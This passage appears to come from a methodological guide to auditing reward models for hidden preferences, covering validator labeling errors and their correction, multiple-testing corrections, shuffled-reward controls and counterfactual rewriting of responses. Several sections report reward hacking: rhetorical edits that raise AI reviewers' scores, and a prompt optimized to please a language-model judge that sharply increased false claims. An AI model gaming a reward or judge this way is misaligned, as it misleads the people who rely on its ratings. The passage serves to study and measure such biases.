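$$p_{\text{observed}} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p).$$

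Suppose an attribute is present in 30% of high-reward texts and 20% of low-reward ones. A validator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would mark it as present in 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5% of the high-reward texts and 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% of the low-reward ones, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the true difference is always multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's $J$. Here $J$ is 0.85, so the investigator needs about 43% more texts to detect the difference than with an error-free validator.

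The same validator shrinks the measured reward gap much more when the attribute is rare. If 1% of texts have the attribute, the validator correctly marks 0.9% of all texts and wrongly marks another 4.95%. Only about 15% of the texts it marks have the attribute, so a true gap of 1 point is measured as about 0.15.

In both examples the errors make a real difference harder to find. Errors that depend on the reward group can do the opposite. Suppose no text has the attribute at all, but the validator wrongly reports it in 10% of high-reward texts and 5% of low-reward ones. High-reward texts might, for instance, be longer and give it more chances to be wrong. With 1,000 texts on each side, and treating them as independent, the test statistic is

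$$z = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.10 \times 0.90}{1000} + \dfrac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}}} \approx 4.3.$$

A $z$ above about 2 usually counts as significant. With 100 texts on each side, $z$ would have been 1.3, and the investigator would probably have dropped the hypothesis. With 10,000 it would have been 13.5, so more data would have made the investigator more certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

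Hiding the reward does not prevent this, because the validator still reads the features of the text that earned the reward. Errors that cancel out overall can also still distort the comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a model scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. If each error is 2.5 points, the average error is zero, but the measured difference between the groups is off by 5 points.

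### How often this happens in practice

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared random annotation errors with errors concentrated in one group of patients, using a simulation of 10,000 patient records. The task was to estimate a drug's effect on reported side effects, and the true effect was 1.0. An annotator that was 85% accurate, with random mistakes, gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was 94% accurate but missed side effects mainly in treated patients gave 0.37, and another that was 94% accurate but missed them mainly in untreated patients gave 1.43. The two more accurate annotators erred in opposite directions, and both of their estimates were further from the true effect than the least accurate annotator's.

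They then had eight language models rescore the essays from a trial of a literacy program. The human scores had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44. When they had models relabel Russian television news, some models' labels reversed the original finding about whether officials get credit for good economic news.

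Baumann and colleagues provide the broadest measurement. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed another 4%. Random labels produced false differences only about 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's false positives came largely from errors that were related to the groups. Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. In one task, some labels with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

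These figures probably overstate the risk for a current validator checking a concrete attribute. The strongest models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and tasks such as identifying political ideology are much harder than spotting a closing offer of help. The human-labeled sample can also miss a real difference, and the study would then count a model that found it as producing a false positive. But newer models have not removed the problem. In *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), the models that labeled financial headlines and congressional bills included GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and changing only the model or the prompt still changed the size and sometimes the direction of the results.

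### Correcting the marks with hand labels

A person can find these errors by labeling a random sample from each reward group, using the validator's wording but without seeing the rewards or the validator's marks. For D5, Zhong and colleagues reserved half of each text collection for the final test, sampled texts from it, and had three paid annotators judge each one, so no model's labeling errors could affect the result.

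A quick check is to read 20 of the texts that the validator marked as having the attribute. In the example where the attribute doesn't exist, all 20 would be mistakes, and the investigator could stop there. But those 20 can't show how many texts with the attribute the validator missed, so estimating a difference still requires the random sample.

Ludwig and colleagues explain how to use such a sample to correct the result. On each hand-labeled text, the validator's error is its mark minus the human's, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The bias in the measured difference is the average error in the high-reward group minus the average error in the low-reward group, and the investigator subtracts this bias from the measured difference. In the first example, the average errors are +0.5 and +2 points, so the bias is −1.5 points and the corrected difference is 8.5 − (−1.5) = 10 points. In the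 second, the bias is 10 − 5 = 5 points and the corrected difference is zero.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the hand-labeled sample is small. These are the approximate results for the first example, assuming the estimates come out exactly as expected:

| Data on each side | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 validator marks, uncorrected | 8.5 | 4.7 to 12.3 |
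| 200 hand labels alone | 10 | 1.6 to 18.4 |
| 1,000 validator marks, corrected with 200 hand labels | 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| Unlimited validator marks, corrected with 200 hand labels | 10 | 5.1 to 14.9 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest only because it ignores the validator's errors. The last row shows that only more hand labels, not more automated judgments, can remove the uncertainty about how often the validator is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same limit. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the validator's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no can also make the combined estimate more precise.

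Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For the first example, the correction gives (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 30% and (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays valid when the attribute is more common in the new texts than in the hand-labeled ones, provided that sensitivity and specificity don't change. Measuring sensitivity and specificity once for both reward groups is therefore valid only if they are the same in each group.

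Applying the same correction to both groups would make the second example worse. The validator's specificity is 0.90 for high-reward texts and 0.95 for low-reward ones. If the investigator used the average, 0.925, for both, along with a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected difference would be 5/0.825, or about 6.1 points, when the true difference is zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case while comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. The judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. For one judge, $J$ was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where 0 would be no better than chance. A shared correction produced a confidently negative difference although the true difference was positive. An investigator should therefore measure the validator's errors separately for high-reward and low-reward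 texts.

Correcting a validator's marks is sometimes no better than using the hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected marks can beat the same number of hand labels. If the validator's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it must be at least 85% accurate. None of the seven language models they tested met the condition when predicting people's choices between chatbots, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier dataset. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrected estimates had fewer false positives but missed many more real differences, so a corrected interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the reward model neither favors nor disfavors the attribute.

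### A second validator, or a program

Running a second validator from another provider costs little and needs no hand labels. If the two give clearly different reward gaps, at least one of them is wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends reconsidering the definition when models persistently disagree, and reading the texts they disagree on helps with this. Those texts are a poor sample for the correction, though, because the validator's error rate on them probably differs from its rate elsewhere. Agreement is only partly reassuring, because two models can share a weakness, such as giving long, polished answers credit for qualities they lack.

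For some attributes, a short program can replace the validator. It can check for "Hope this helps!", count words or find triple spaces, and it gives the same answer every time. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that uses coded checks of length and formatting. A program can still measure the wrong thing. If the attribute is "ends with an offer of help", a program that looks for a final question mark would miss "Let me know if you'd like more" and would count a rhetorical question. The investigator can either have a person check a sample of the program's results or narrow the hypothesis to "ends with a question mark", which the program can test exactly.

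## How false positives arise and how to control them

Even if the validator never makes a mistake, chance can produce false positives. Suppose a proposer suggests 320 attributes, none related to the reward. The investigator tests each one on held-out data and accepts those with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large as the measured one would occur less than 5% of the time if no real difference existed. Each attribute has a 5% chance of passing, so the investigator should expect 320 × 0.05 = 16 false positives.

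The share of false positives in the final list depends on how many real attributes the proposer suggests. If the proposer also suggests 80 real attributes and the test detects 80% of them, the final list has 64 real attributes and 16 false ones. If it suggests only 20 real ones, the list has 16 of each. The threshold is 0.05 in both cases, so the investigator can't use it alone to judge how far to trust the list.

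### Two corrections for many tests

The two standard corrections are Bonferroni, which uses one strict cutoff for every test, and Benjamini–Hochberg, whose cutoff rises with each p-value's rank. Here they are applied to ten p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
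| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cutoff of 0.005 here, and keeps the two p-values below it. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies that cutoff by each one's rank. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its own cutoff and keeps it and all smaller ones. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is within its cutoff of 0.025 and no later one qualifies, so the method keeps five. If the third p-value had been 0.016, it would have missed its cutoff of 0.015 but still been kept, because the fifth qualifies.

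Bonferroni guarantees that the chance of even one false positive on the list is at most 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees that the share of false positives on the list is at most 5% on average, counting an empty list as zero. This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. A stricter version that allows any relation between the tests would keep only the first of these ten.

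The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers the whole list, not a selection from it. If a list of 100 attributes includes five false ones, an investigator who reports only the ten most surprising could easily report all five.

Duplicates can make the share of false positives look smaller than it is. Suppose 300 of 340 proposals are unrelated to the reward and the other 40 are rewordings of one real preference, all with tiny p-values. Those 40 raise the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff to about 0.006, which lets in about two of the unrelated attributes. Two false positives out of 42 is within the guarantee, but after merging the rewordings, the investigator has one real preference and two false ones. Under Bonferroni, duplicates instead make real preferences harder to detect, because each copy makes the cutoff stricter without adding an idea. Merging duplicates before testing avoids both problems.

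### Searching and testing on the same texts

Both corrections require a count of the attributes considered, but a proposer that reads the texts chooses from far more attributes than it reports. Suppose the responses vary in 1,000 ways, none related to the reward, and the proposer reports the ten that differ most between the high-reward and low-reward groups. About five of the 1,000 will have p-values below 0.005 by chance, and those five will be among the ten. If the investigator tests the ten on the same texts, using a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.005 (0.05/10), about five will pass, and all of them will be false positives. On fresh texts, each of the ten has a 0.5% chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives falls from 5 to 0.05.

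Testing on fresh texts makes the correction valid again, because those texts played no part in choosing the ten descriptions. The correction is still needed, as the 16 false positives at the start of this section show. The texts also stop being fresh once someone uses the results to decide what to test next.

Rewording an attribute is the easiest way to make this mistake. Suppose "ends with an offer of more help" gets a p-value of 0.08 on the held-out data. The investigator reads the exceptions, changes the attribute to "ends with a question offering more help", and gets 0.03. The new wording is a new hypothesis based partly on the held-out texts, so it needs testing on other prompts. Narrowing the topic after a disappointing result is just as risky. An investigator who checks 20 topics separately has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the attribute has no effect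 in any of them.

Automated systems can revise hypotheses this way many times. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, describe ExperiGen, in which one agent proposes a hypothesis, another tests it, and the results guide several rounds of refinement. For each starting idea, the system divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of rounds. That still allows a 5% chance of error per idea, so 30 worthless ideas would produce about 1.5 false positives. The true number could be higher, because each refinement uses results from the same data. In their main comparison with other methods, Sengupta and colleagues count only hypotheses that are also significant on held-out data.

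### Why the winners look too strong

Even a real attribute usually looks stronger than it is if it has just passed a significance test. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.1 points and the standard error of the estimate is also 0.1. The estimate has to reach about 0.2 to be significant at 0.05, so only overestimates pass, and they average 0.25. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases this exaggeration. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the estimates that pass average 0.32.

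The shrinkage on fresh data can be large or small. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had language models make claims about how design choices affect a neural network's accuracy, then checked each claim exactly against tables of results for every design. An automated optimizer searched for better ways to prompt the models, and one procedure it found scored 1.67 during the search but only 1.25 in fresh runs. After correcting a flaw in the score, Yang and Shi compared 19 evaluations, and the same procedure stood out, leading ordinary prompting by 1.98. In 24 fresh runs its lead was 1.77, a much smaller drop.

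An investigator should therefore estimate the final reward gap on texts that were not used to choose the attribute, such as a third set like the one Wang and colleagues held out.

### Running the pipeline on shuffled rewards

A pipeline that uses several language models can violate the assumptions behind a statistical correction without anyone noticing. The investigator can measure the pipeline's false positives directly by running it on data with nothing to find.

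To create such data, the investigator shuffles the rewards among the responses to each prompt. If four answers about boiling eggs have rewards of 2.4, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the shuffle reassigns those four numbers among them at random. The texts and the spread of rewards within each prompt stay the same, but any association between an attribute and the reward is now due to chance. Shuffling across prompts would also mix up the reward differences between prompts, so the control would no longer resemble the real run.

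The investigator then reruns the whole pipeline on the shuffled rewards, from sorting the responses into groups to the final test. Any description that passes the final test is a false positive. Retesting only the original proposals against the shuffled rewards would cost less, but it would skip the stage at which the proposer picks attributes that happen to fit.

If 30 attributes pass the test in the real run and an average of three pass in 20 shuffled runs, about three of the 30 are probably false positives. A single shuffled run is weak evidence of how many false positives to expect. Even if no attribute passes in 20 shuffled runs, the true average could still be as high as 0.15 false positives per run.

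In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a similar control for POPPER, a system whose agents design and run statistical tests of a hypothesis. They randomly reordered the values within each column of their datasets, which destroyed any relation between columns, and counted how often the system still declared a hypothesis supported. At a nominal error rate of 10%, POPPER did so in 8% to 10% of cases. Three simpler agents that wrote and ran their own analyses had error rates between 0% and 15%, and a version of one that used o1, a stronger reasoning model, reached 25% on one dataset.

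Shuffling doesn't detect every kind of error, because it also breaks the link between the reward and any confounder, such as the overall quality of a response, and between the reward and a validator's mistakes. A pipeline can therefore report no attributes on shuffled data and still report confounded ones on real data. Findeis and colleagues used a different control, reversed preferences, which checks whether a proposer uses the choices at all.

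### Testing patterns written as code

*UNMASK* describes a system that combines several of these safeguards when looking for surface patterns that text classifiers rely on. In the main experiment, the classifiers labeled pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

GPT-4o reads small batches of examples and proposes patterns, each with a plain description and a line of Python code that returns true or false. It doesn't see the labels, so it can't favor patterns that happen to match them, and the researchers can safely test its proposals on the same examples. In a reward model audit, this would mean giving the proposer the responses but not their rewards. The disadvantage is that the proposer has no information about which differences matter, so many of its proposals will be irrelevant.

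In the main experiment, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second model checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the lines that didn't. After the system removed faulty code and duplicates, 172 patterns remained.

The system then divides the examples into two parts and applies Fisher's exact test to every combination of pattern and label in the larger part. The test compares how often the label occurs with and without the pattern, and calculates how likely such an uneven result would be if the two were unrelated. It is exact for small counts, so it suits rare patterns. A combination has to pass a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. The minimum excludes trivial differences, which become significant with enough data. The combination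 must then be significant in the smaller part too, again with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Among the combinations that pass, the system groups those that tend to occur together, keeps one from each group and returns the ten with the highest scores.

These tests show that the patterns are associated with labels in the data, so the next stage checks whether a classifier uses them. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's predicted probability for the associated label falls. The BERT classifier relied on nine of the ten patterns, and the RoBERTa classifier relied on six.

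The pattern with the largest odds ratio, 10.0, failed this check for both classifiers. It combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by about 7 points on average, close to the drop for several confirmed patterns. But the researchers had only 27 usable edits, and they calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the pattern doesn't affect the classifiers' predictions.

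The causal check made much more difference on two collections of film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "awful" passed the statistical tests easily, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples had a significant effect, and the average change was under one percentage point. BERT was presumably responding to the sentiment of the whole review, which the edits preserved.

The researchers also ran the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses that developers use to evaluate reward models. They searched each of its six subsets separately:

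| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Rejected responses exceed 300 words | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Chosen responses apologize | 25.5 |
| Ties | 195 | Rejected responses are much longer than the prompt | 2.0 |
| Math | 4 | Chosen responses include "let me help you solve this step by step" | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Chosen responses have Markdown headers | 2.8 |
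| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates survived | n/a |

Testing 95 patterns unrelated to which response was chosen at 0.05 without a correction would produce about five false positives, so the empty last row suggests that the correction prevented them. The chosen and rejected responses in that subset could still differ. If each prompt sets its own rule, a pattern that makes one response correct may make another wrong, and a search for patterns common to the whole subset would miss it.

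One pattern that replicated in the Ties subset was the presence of a Harry Potter house name, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The researchers attribute it to the topic rather than to any general bias. It probably replicated because the system splits the data by individual example, which can put answers to the same question in both parts. Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same part would have made this pattern less likely to replicate.

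This run used no reward model, so its results describe the benchmark's labels, although *UNMASK* presents some of them as recovering known reward model biases. Apologies are common among the chosen responses in the Safety subset, presumably because declining is often the right answer there. A reward model may or may not favor the apology itself. To test this, an investigator would have to score the responses with a reward model instead of using the labels, then edit out the apologies and score them again.

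### Stopping early and adding tests

An investigator can save money by testing attributes on a few prompts first and dropping the unpromising ones. But checking the results repeatedly produces more false positives. Someone who tests at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly accept an unrelated attribute about 14% of the time.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter thresholds early on to limit false positives. Its system looks for details that change a language model's decisions about job candidates, loans or university admissions but aren't cited in the model's written reasoning. One model reads 30 inputs, without seeing the decisions, and proposes concepts such as an applicant's gender. The system then makes two versions of each test input, with and without the concept, and counts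 the cases in which only one version gets a yes. If the concept has no effect, each version should get the yes in about half of those cases.

The system starts with 200 inputs and doubles the number sampled at each stage. It sets its early thresholds using the O'Brien-Fleming rule. If the final threshold were 0.05, a concept would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to be accepted a quarter of the way through the data and below about 0.006 halfway. The system also drops a concept when simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance by the end. Together, these rules reduce the number of model calls by about a third.

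Arcuschin and colleagues also count every concept that enters testing in their Bonferroni correction, including those they later drop. If they counted only the ones they kept, dropping each weak concept would make it easier for the rest to pass.

In the hiring task, the system rediscovered gender and race preferences that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found that one model favored candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. The paper describes its effect sizes of 3 to 5 percentage points as lower bounds, because the strict tests screen out borderline cases. That reasoning makes sense for the number of biases but not for their size, because strict thresholds tend to inflate the estimates that pass, and stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong inflates them further.

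POPPER solves a different problem, in which the investigator keeps thinking of new tests for the same hypothesis and wants to stop when the evidence is sufficient. Huang and colleagues convert each p-value into an e-value:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value $p$ becomes an e-value of $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect. If the null is true, the payout averages at most one dollar. Reinvesting the winnings in each new test multiplies the e-values together. Under the null, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so the investigator can stop as soon as the product reaches 20 and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

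Three tests with p-values of 0.03 each give e-values of about 2.9, and their product is 24, which exceeds the threshold of 20. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach that threshold. The requirement is this strict because the method allows testing to stop at any time.

The guarantee depends on choosing each test before looking at the data it will use, so POPPER's design agent sees only column names and descriptions. Each test must also be relevant, meaning its null hypothesis must be true whenever the main one is. When Huang and colleagues removed the model that checks relevance, the error rate on two biological datasets rose from about 8% to between 30% and 34%. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the error rate to 78% on one of them. Every version used the same mathematics, which can't correct for irrelevant tests or badly calculated p-values.

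POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. With 320 attributes, a Bonferroni correction would raise the required product from 20 to 6,400. An investigator could use POPPER to test a few important attributes on successive batches of new prompts.

### How often generated hypotheses fail

Sengupta and colleagues report that data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses that ExperiGen had accepted, compared with 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods.

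HypotheSAEs, an earlier method, found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker in the US Congress. The association was highly significant and would have appeared in any new sample of the same speeches. But the majority party uses the phrase to manage routine business, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. ExperiGen found the same association, then checked which party held the majority and rejected the hypothesis. No correction for multiple testing would have caught this error, because the association was real but was explained by majority status rather than party.

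Yang and Shi didn't need reviewers because they could check claims against complete tables. When they simply asked current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for ten claims, 10% to 31% were false, depending on the model and the table. The models hadn't seen the results, so they were working mostly from prior knowledge. Random guesses would have been false at least 86% of the time.

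The share of false claims rose to between 57% and 74% when the models used a procedure optimized to raise a language-model judge's ratings. For Claude Opus 5.5 on one table, the judge's average rating rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20, while the share of false claims rose from 10% to 58%. The optimized instructions excluded the two kinds of claim most likely to be true, on the grounds that experts would find them too obvious. An investigator who asks a proposer for surprising attributes should expect more of them to be false, and should judge how interesting they are only after testing them.

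Yang and Shi also repeatedly confirmed a result of their own that turned out to be false. They were testing whether models make more surprising true claims after seeing the results of some experiments. To measure surprise, they asked other models how likely it was that an effect would be higher under some condition, and subtracted the answer from 100% to get the probability of "lower". This wrongly counted "no difference" as "lower", so true claims that an effect was lower never qualified as surprising. After seeing experimental results, some models made more claims that an effect was higher, which raised their scores. The gain passed three rounds of tests that the researchers had specified in advance, but disappeared when they asked about all three outcomes. Repeating a test on fresh data protects against chance, but not against an error in the measurement itself.

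### The cost of being strict

Strict correction for multiple testing can cause tests to miss most real reward gaps. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a certain gap at a threshold of 0.05 has about a 16% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 320 attributes.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept this trade deliberately and acknowledge that their system misses small effects. When they ran the loan task five times on the same model, a gender preference appeared in every run and a preference for English proficiency in four. The list of concepts differed between runs, but the results never conflicted. In another test, they secretly instructed a model to apply known biases, and the system found 34 of 40. The six misses came from the step that checks the model's reasoning, not from the statistics.

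An investigator can easily plant a preference in a reward model audit by adding half a point to the recorded reward of every response that has a chosen attribute. If the pipeline misses the planted preference, its failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that the reward model has none. Repeating the test with smaller additions shows how weak a preference has to be before the pipeline misses it.

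Collecting more data is often the best way to make up for the lower chance of detection, because an investigator can sample new responses and score them with the reward model. After correcting for 320 tests, restoring the 80% chance of detection takes about 2.7 times as many prompts. The extra computation is modest if a program can check the attribute, but may be substantial if a language model has to read every response.

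The right correction also depends on how the results will be used. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of attributes to test by rewriting, since a few false entries waste only a few rewrites, while a missed attribute gets no further test. Bonferroni is better for a short list of final claims, especially if the developer plans to retrain the reward model based on them.

Attributes that fail either correction should stay in the records with their intervals. An interval of −0.02 to 0.03 points for the reward gap rules out a large association, while one of −0.1 to 0.9 means the investigator needs more prompts.

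## Testing for cause by rewriting responses

An attribute can pass every statistical test and still have no effect on the reward. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every 100 words and ignores everything else. Long answers tend to need subheadings, so answers with subheadings average 400 words and answers without them average 250, a reward gap of 1.5 points. But if an editor adds three two-word subheadings to an answer, the reward rises by only 0.06 points, all from the six extra words.

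An investigator who suspects that length affects reward can include it in a regression, but a regression controls only for the attributes someone measured. High-reward answers may also be more accurate, more polite or better organized. An ideal edit changes one attribute and leaves all others unchanged, including those nobody thought to measure.

### Editing one attribute and rescoring

The investigator takes a held-out response, has the rewriter add or remove the attribute, and scores both versions with the same reward model. The average difference in score over many prompts estimates the attribute's effect.

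Adding an attribute can change the reward by a different amount than removing it, so Reber and colleagues define a separate effect for each. Suppose 20% of responses end with an offer of help. Removing the offer from those responses lowers their reward by 0.5 points on average, while adding one to the others raises theirs by only 0.1, perhaps because the offers already appear where they fit best. The average effect over all responses is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The 0.1 is the relevant figure for predicting whether training will make offers more common, because it is what a policy would gain by adding offers where it now makes none.

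### How an edit can mislead

The simplest failure is that the rewriter doesn't add the attribute. If it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the text alone, a true effect of 0.5 points will be measured as 0.35. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, then change it back. The result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them, until it was told not to.

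The rewriter may also change attributes other than the one being tested. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), Llama 3 8B edited texts to be more humorous, and the edited text was more offensive than a control in 99% of comparisons. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, but newer models also make unnecessary edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models broken programs for which the smallest repair was known. GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of them on its first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Ordinary prose has no known smallest edit, so excess changes are harder to notice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and treats language model rewrites as approximations.

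Even a faithful rewrite may score higher because it is more polished. Language models often correct spelling and tidy formatting without being asked. The rewriter's usual phrasing may also raise the score, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased toward the styles of particular models.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 conference papers using six pairs of opposite edits. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised the overall score from AI reviewers by 0.19 points on average. The opposite edit, blending the contributions into the narrative, also raised it, by 0.05 points. Someone who had tested only the second edit might have concluded that the reviewers preferred understated papers.

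Editing in both directions helps to expose this problem, and so does a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) tests whether a language model relies on finding the correct answer in a passage. It measures the effect of masking the answer, then subtracts the effect of a placebo, which masks a different span of the same size. For a closing offer of help, the placebo could rephrase the last sentence without adding an offer.

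A different rewriter can also change the result, so Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) measured the difference between two styles of written reasoning, first with rewrites by the model under test and then with rewrites by a shared model. The direction of the effect differed between the two sets of rewrites in 18 of 52 comparisons. In one style, the shared model's texts were typically 17% to 45% longer, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

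Finally, the edited text may be unlike anything the policy would write. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often favors triple spaces between words, which language models almost never produce. Suppose a policy uses triple spaces in one of every billion responses and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. If triple spacing raises the reward by 1 point, its odds at the optimum are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times higher, so it would still appear in only one response in 45,000. With a gain of 2 points, it would appear in about a third of responses. In practice, training can't reinforce an attribute that the policy never produces, so the investigator should report how often the policy produces the attribute as well as how much it changes the reward.

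### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE, in 2024, to cancel out the rewriter's polish. The rewriter changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the investigator compares the two rewritten versions with each other, leaving out the original. Suppose polish adds 0.4 points to any response the rewriter has edited, however many times, and the attribute adds 0.1:

| Starting response | Original reward | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
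|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the attribute | 2.0 | 2.5 (attribute added) | 2.4 (removed again) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Has the attribute | 2.1 | 2.4 (attribute removed) | 2.5 (restored) | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With one rewrite, the effect looks five times too large when the rewriter adds the attribute. When the rewriter removes it, the polish raises the reward more than losing the attribute lowers it, and the attribute appears to lower the reward. The two rewritten versions are equally polished, so their rewards differ by 0.1 in both rows.

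Real responses show the same pattern. One answer in their data, about first-person shooter games, began in lower case with careless punctuation and had a reward of 0.117. GPT-4o made it longer and tidied the prose, which raised the reward to 0.155. GPT-4o then shortened the new version, which stayed tidy and scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0.007 when the two rewrites are compared.

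The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side changes must be the same on average whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must affect the score equally with and without the attribute. Suppose the rewriter adds enough polish to raise the score by 0.4 points in versions with the attribute, but by only 0.1 in versions without it. The rewritten versions of the response in the first row would then score 2.5 and 2.1, and RATE would report an effect of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

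This can easily happen when an attribute is hard to change by itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied RATE to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. The tested models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. In the paper's sample rewrite for length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that recommends 30 minutes of aerobic activity a day and mentions cortisol. The longer version contains new facts and more jargon, and shortening it again would probably remove both. These side changes therefore depend on the direction of the edit, so rewriting twice wouldn't cancel them.

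An investigator can look for such failures by resampling the data. Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and selected samples of film reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Length should have had almost no effect on the classifier, regardless of how they selected the reviews. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite fell further below zero as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew. The second rewrite adds little expense, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60 at 2024 prices.

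### Counting reversed preferences

Edits can also explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, listed 15 attributes in advance, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a pair of responses and edits around them, making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues call an edited response a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's flip rate is the share of pairs in which its edit reverses the preference.

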